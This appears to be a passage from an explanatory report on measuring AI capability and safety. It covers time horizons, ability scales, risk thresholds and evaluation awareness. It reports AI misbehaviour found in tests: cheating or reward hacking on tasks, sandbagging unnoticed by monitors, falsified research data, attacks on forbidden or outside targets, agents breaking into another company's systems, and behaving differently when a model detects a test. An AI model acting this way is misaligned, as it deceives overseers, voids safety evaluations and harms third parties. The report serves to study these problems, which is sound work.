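The 80% horizon, read from the same curve, is 48 minutes here, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking all of it, though it still allows one failure in five. Neither figure measures how long the AI system itself takes, which may be a few minutes for a task that takes a person hours.

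### How far the horizon has risen

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives most of the early values below. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites the one for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
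| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | reported June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

In the January results, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects the long-term trend.

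The more serious problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures to use in fitting the curve, so its horizon is an extrapolation, like an ADeLe ability above level 5.

The three values for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different ways of scoring cheating, meaning runs in which the model got a task marked as done without doing it as intended. An invented case shows why this can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts eight 16-hour tasks. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails one. With the same slope as before, and using only these tasks, the horizon would be:

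| Treatment of the three cheated runs | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 8 (50%) | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 4 of 5 (80%) | 79 hours |
| Count them as successes | 7 of 8 (88%) | 152 hours |

Each way of scoring cheating measures something different. Counting it as failure is right for a customer who needs the work done. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of useful work.

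METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, that is over a year of progress. METR does not consider the figures robust, and they support little more than the claim that the model can do many tasks that take people a working day.

### Whose time, and on what work

Even a precise horizon would depend on whose work was timed. An engineer who has worked on a program for years might fix a fault in 30 minutes, while a capable newcomer, who first has to find the right file, might take three hours. If METR timed newcomers, a three-hour horizon would correspond to 30 minutes of the experienced engineer's work. Timing newcomers wouldn't distort the growth rate if the ratio were the same for all tasks, but it would change what the horizon means to an employer.

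A system's horizon also depends on the kind of work tested. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers takes a person a long time and a computer almost none, so a test full of such problems would give a calculator a long horizon. METR avoids this by choosing tasks in software and related fields, where the time people take is a reasonable guide to how hard the work is for current models. But a horizon measured on these tasks doesn't show how a model would do on a day's work as a nurse or a lawyer, or on work that is hard to score automatically.

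ADeLe's volume scale is also based on how long a task would take a human, but a language model estimates that time from a rubric, whereas METR measures it. Above the lowest levels, each level represents ten times as much time as the one before, and level 5 begins at about 16 hours. The outside analysis found that the best models' scores on this scale had risen roughly in a straight line over the years. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means the length of tasks grew exponentially, as in METR's data. The absolute values aren't comparable, because ADeLe's items are exam questions and METR's are practical tasks.

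Volume is only the eighth most useful of ADeLe's 19 ratings for predicting success. The ADeLe Team argues that a single dimension such as time has limited power to explain and predict performance, and its results support this for exam questions. Those results don't show that time predicts success poorly on METR's tasks, which vary much more in length.

### What each kind of scale is good for

A task can take a long time because it contains many easy steps or because one step is very hard. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps only 60% of the time, even if every step is easy. Zhou and colleagues use this distinction to reinterpret *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues in which models failed at puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there were enough pieces. In the ADeLe ratings, larger puzzles differ from smaller ones mainly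 in volume, while the reasoning demands stay around the middle levels. The failures therefore show that the models can't carry out long procedures reliably, but they are poor evidence that the models can't reason.

A time horizon can't separate these two causes. A developer who wants to know what to improve, or a customer whose work makes unusual demands, would get more from a profile of abilities. The profile is also easier to extend, because a language model can rate thousands of new items quickly, whereas timing three people on each of a hundred 16-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of skilled work.

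That expense gives METR a unit that people already understand. A manager can compare a four-hour horizon with the length of jobs in her own department, but would need to read several rubrics to make sense of an ability of 4.3. The human times are also measurements that another group could repeat, whereas demand levels are judgements.

Fitted scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index need neither rubrics nor timed workers, so they can include old models and any benchmark with published scores. That makes them the most practical choice for comparing many systems at once. But, as the ADeLe Team points out, factor analysis of such scores can't detect an ability that every model in the data has, or that every model lacks, because the models don't differ in it. A rubric can still describe that ability, and a test can measure it.

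New competitors can't change the levels on an anchored scale, but the organisation that maintains it can, by changing the rater, the people it times or how it scores cheating. A regulator who set a threshold of 16 hours would have to fix all such choices in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below that threshold under one scoring rule and far above it under the other two.

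## What benchmark results can show about safety

Even if everyone agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol was above a 16-hour threshold, a regulator would still have to decide what the result implies about safety. Different evidence is needed for each of the three claims that people use tests to make about a dangerous act such as breaking into a protected computer: that a system can do it, that it cannot, and that it can but would not do it in ordinary use.

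### Can, cannot and would not

Benchmark results can most easily show that a system is able to do something. If a system breaks into a well-protected test computer without help, it has that ability, no matter how often it fails on other attempts. The evaluator only has to check that the success was genuine.

Showing that a system cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can, because a system can fail for reasons unrelated to ability. It may refuse, lack a tool, run out of time or get a poor prompt. A failure is therefore evidence of inability only if the evaluator drew out the system's best performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, calls its ability results a "lower bound", because better prompts, more training or longer runs could reveal greater ability.

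One test in the card has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%, which is below the 80% expert level that OpenAI uses as a threshold. But the model refused or only partly answered 16 questions. When OpenAI counts these as successes, the score is 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. So Astra is below the threshold only if a refusal counts as a lack of knowledge. For its most dangerous biology tests, OpenAI also used a version of the model trained to help with requests that the public version refuses.

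A system might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had told the model to underperform, so the finding doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag. But it weakens any future argument that uses a failed test as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

The claim that a model would not do something harmful is about its propensity. Testing that claim requires situations that resemble ordinary use, and many runs, because harmful acts may be rare. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 of those runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified data. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could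 be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

A model that behaves safely in one test may not do so in another, and repeating the first test won't reveal this. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated a different hacking exercise, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of that exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

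### From a score to a decision

The leading developers publish frameworks that link levels of ability to precautions. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which has a High and a Critical level for each kind of risk. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Testing that directly would require novices in a laboratory, so OpenAI mainly compares the model with experts on questions about laboratory work:

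| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two thresholds on its unadjusted scores and three after the adjustment. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, but says that studies of real laboratory work might change this classification. It is also considering retiring two of the tests because they may be saturated.

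The decision that Astra is not Critical in biology rests on four tests in which it had to predict experimental results, such as how mutations change a protein's function. Astra missed the threshold in all four, scoring 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on the protein test. OpenAI says it found most of these thresholds difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The results are reasonable evidence that Astra is weak at these predictions, but weaker evidence that it couldn't help an expert design a new pathogen, which is what the Critical level is about.

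Anthropic's decisions also depend on judgement. In November 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its second biology threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what number would have changed it. Publishing a number would let outsiders check the decision, but it could also force a bad decision if the test is a poor proxy for the danger. A developer might therefore reasonably publish a number and explain any departure from it.

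The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this testing. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can also put a model in this category because of its abilities, using benchmarks as one kind of evidence. The developer then has to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks. The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before running any test, and it doesn't fall when a model refuses to answer questions, as a benchmark score can.

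### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, though it had not concluded that it had. Because OpenAI no longer had good evidence of an upper limit on Astra's capabilities, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the paused work could have continued until somebody demonstrated an attack.

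In ExploitBench, one of its tests, a system has to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the benchmark could no longer set an upper limit on Astra's ability.

The score may also be too high. A system gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the program, so 100% is a best-case result. Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one it recalled.

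OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

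The August decision was made because the capability could not be ruled out, and the September decision because there was evidence of it. That evidence is strong for the browser and operating system that Astra attacked. Extending it to "many" critical systems still took judgement, and it was sensible to err on the side of caution.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not forbid release, so the case for releasing it depended on the harder claim that neither Astra nor its users would do serious harm. OpenAI pointed to its monitoring and to tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's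 warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

### Whether safety benchmarks track general ability

A benchmark with "safety" in its description may mostly measure ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this by comparing models' safety scores with an estimate of their general ability. They took 12 ability benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to combine them into one number:

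$$\text{ability}_i = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here z_ij is model i's standardised score on benchmark j, and w_j is the benchmark's weight. For chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between this number and each safety benchmark, and treated correlations below 40% as low.

Ren and colleagues looked at two tests that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability. For Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed LMArena, the correlation was 62.1%. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so by this measure the alignment tests looked much like ability tests. The two alignment tests correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training,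 at 79.8% and 61.5%. A developer could therefore raise either score by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with general capability. A more capable model may cause fewer accidents, and its users benefit whatever the reason. The correlation matters when someone claims that a safety technique worked, because the improvement might have come from scale alone. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

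Later work suggests that the problem varies between kinds of test. In 2026, Desai and colleagues found that scores on the bias test BBQ follow reasoning ability, which fits the safetywashing account. They also found that refusals need separate abilities, which does not fit it. Models also differ widely in reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which found rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last two had higher rates than any of the open-weight models, so ability alone is unlikely to explain the ranking.

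Gray Swan could compare developers because it ran the same test on all of their models. Developers' own reports are harder to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety results alongside ability results for their leading models. But OpenAI warns that safety scores from its earlier system cards generally can't be compared with new ones, because its policies, graders and test items change. A reader can compare Astra with the other models in the same table, but can't easily track a safety score over several years.

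### When a system recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. It can undermine claims that a system "would not" do something in particular, because those claims depend on test behaviour being representative of behaviour in ordinary use. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the sample is biased, and a larger sample will not remove the bias.

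Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of an evaluator's tests, the measured rate is 5.5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 1.9%. The new model looks much safer, although it breaks the rule just as often in ordinary use.

Recent models often show signs of being aware that they are being evaluated. Apollo and OpenAI look for these signs in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic instead uses a judge to score evidence from inside the model, and counts a run if awareness seems to have affected a real choice. Anthropic's figures appear in a blog post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

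| Setting | Earlier models | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, second-highest effort | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| The same tests, highest effort | not given | GPT-6 Astra: 50.6% |
| OpenAI's replays of real coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Anthropic's behavioural audits | Opus 5: 32%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36% | Mythos 5.2: 43% |

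The rows are not comparable with each other, but within each row the newer model has the higher rate. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

A model may also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of the six models studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

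It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, offers two explanations. The model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case suppressing the signals removed a useful defence.

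Some newer results show larger effects. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports a broader experiment with ten models, mostly older ones. They followed rules more often when told that their answers might be monitored, by between 5 and 50 percentage points depending on the model.

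Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

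Success seems to have depended most on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. But evaluators can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by assuming that every model behaves better when watched.

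One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the last step, with another model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is better evidence than tests with artificial temptations provide, but the models may have recognised the test without saying so. When a judge model was shown a real run and Astra's replay and asked which was real, it picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

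### A scale for propensities

Tests of propensity usually report how often a model did something, and that rate depends on the situations in the test, just as an ability score depends on the items. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure propensities the way ADeLe measures abilities, on a scale that doesn't depend on which other models are tested.

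More ability never makes success less likely, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity, such as willingness to take risks. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest average payoff, at $15, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500.

Each item therefore has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a system does well if its propensity θ is between them:

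$$P(\text{success}) = A\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_l)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u-\theta)}}$$

The first fraction falls when θ is too low and the second when it is too high. A is a constant that makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. The slope a is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability at the limits close to 50%. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the limits for the money question at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With their basic slope set to 1, the formula gives:

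| Risk aversion θ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best choice | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

If the upper limit is infinite, the second fraction becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve, so abilities are a special case in which no amount is too much.

The researchers wrote rubrics with levels from −3 to +3 for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering confidently about things one doesn't know. A language model used the rubrics to set each item's limits. Each propensity had about 250 questions, which were easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. The researchers then used prompts to push twelve models towards one extreme or the other. In most cases the measured propensity followed the prompt, with a correlation of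 at least 0.9. Without such a prompt, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking, at −2.79.

They also tested whether propensities help predict performance on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. A predictor given each item's ability demands did slightly better when it was also given the propensity demands. On benchmarks it had not been trained on, its AUROC rose by an average of 0.019 and improved for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.007). On new items from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

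The gain is small, but personality has little room to affect exam results. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when models work as agents or deal with people, though they have not yet tested this. The method has predicted whether models answer questions correctly, which is still far from predicting sabotage or deception. It also relies on how models behave in tests, so a model that recognised the questions as a test could distort its results by behaving differently.

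### Whether more testing makes AI safer

More tests cover more situations, and different groups think of different situations to test. For example, the AI Security Institute's exercise found behaviour that OpenAI's forbidden-target test had missed. Tests can also give warning while there is still time to act. OpenAI tightened its controls almost four weeks before it released Astra because of test results it could not explain away.

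A long list of passed tests can reassure people more than it should. If twenty tests all use artificial situations that a model recognises, they share the same weakness, and passing all of them is little better evidence than passing a few. A safety score can also rise because developers have trained the model on similar situations. OpenAI built two of its tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions after it had finished training the model, which makes those results more convincing, but the next model's developers will already know about these tests.

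Tests of dangerous abilities can also help to create the abilities they measure. Quick automatic scoring helped speech recognition improve for decades, and it would work just as well for improving models' ability to write attacks on software. A developer can train directly on such a test or use the results to find a model's weaknesses. Evaluators can keep the items private, but then outsiders can't check them for errors. The case for building these tests is strongest where developers would improve the ability anyway, as with programming skills that are also useful for attacks, and weaker for abilities with few legitimate uses.

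Testing can also do harm directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI has since moved such tests to more isolated environments with restricted network access. This makes another break-in less likely, but isolated environments rely on simulated tools and invented data, and inconsistencies in these are one way models recognise a test.
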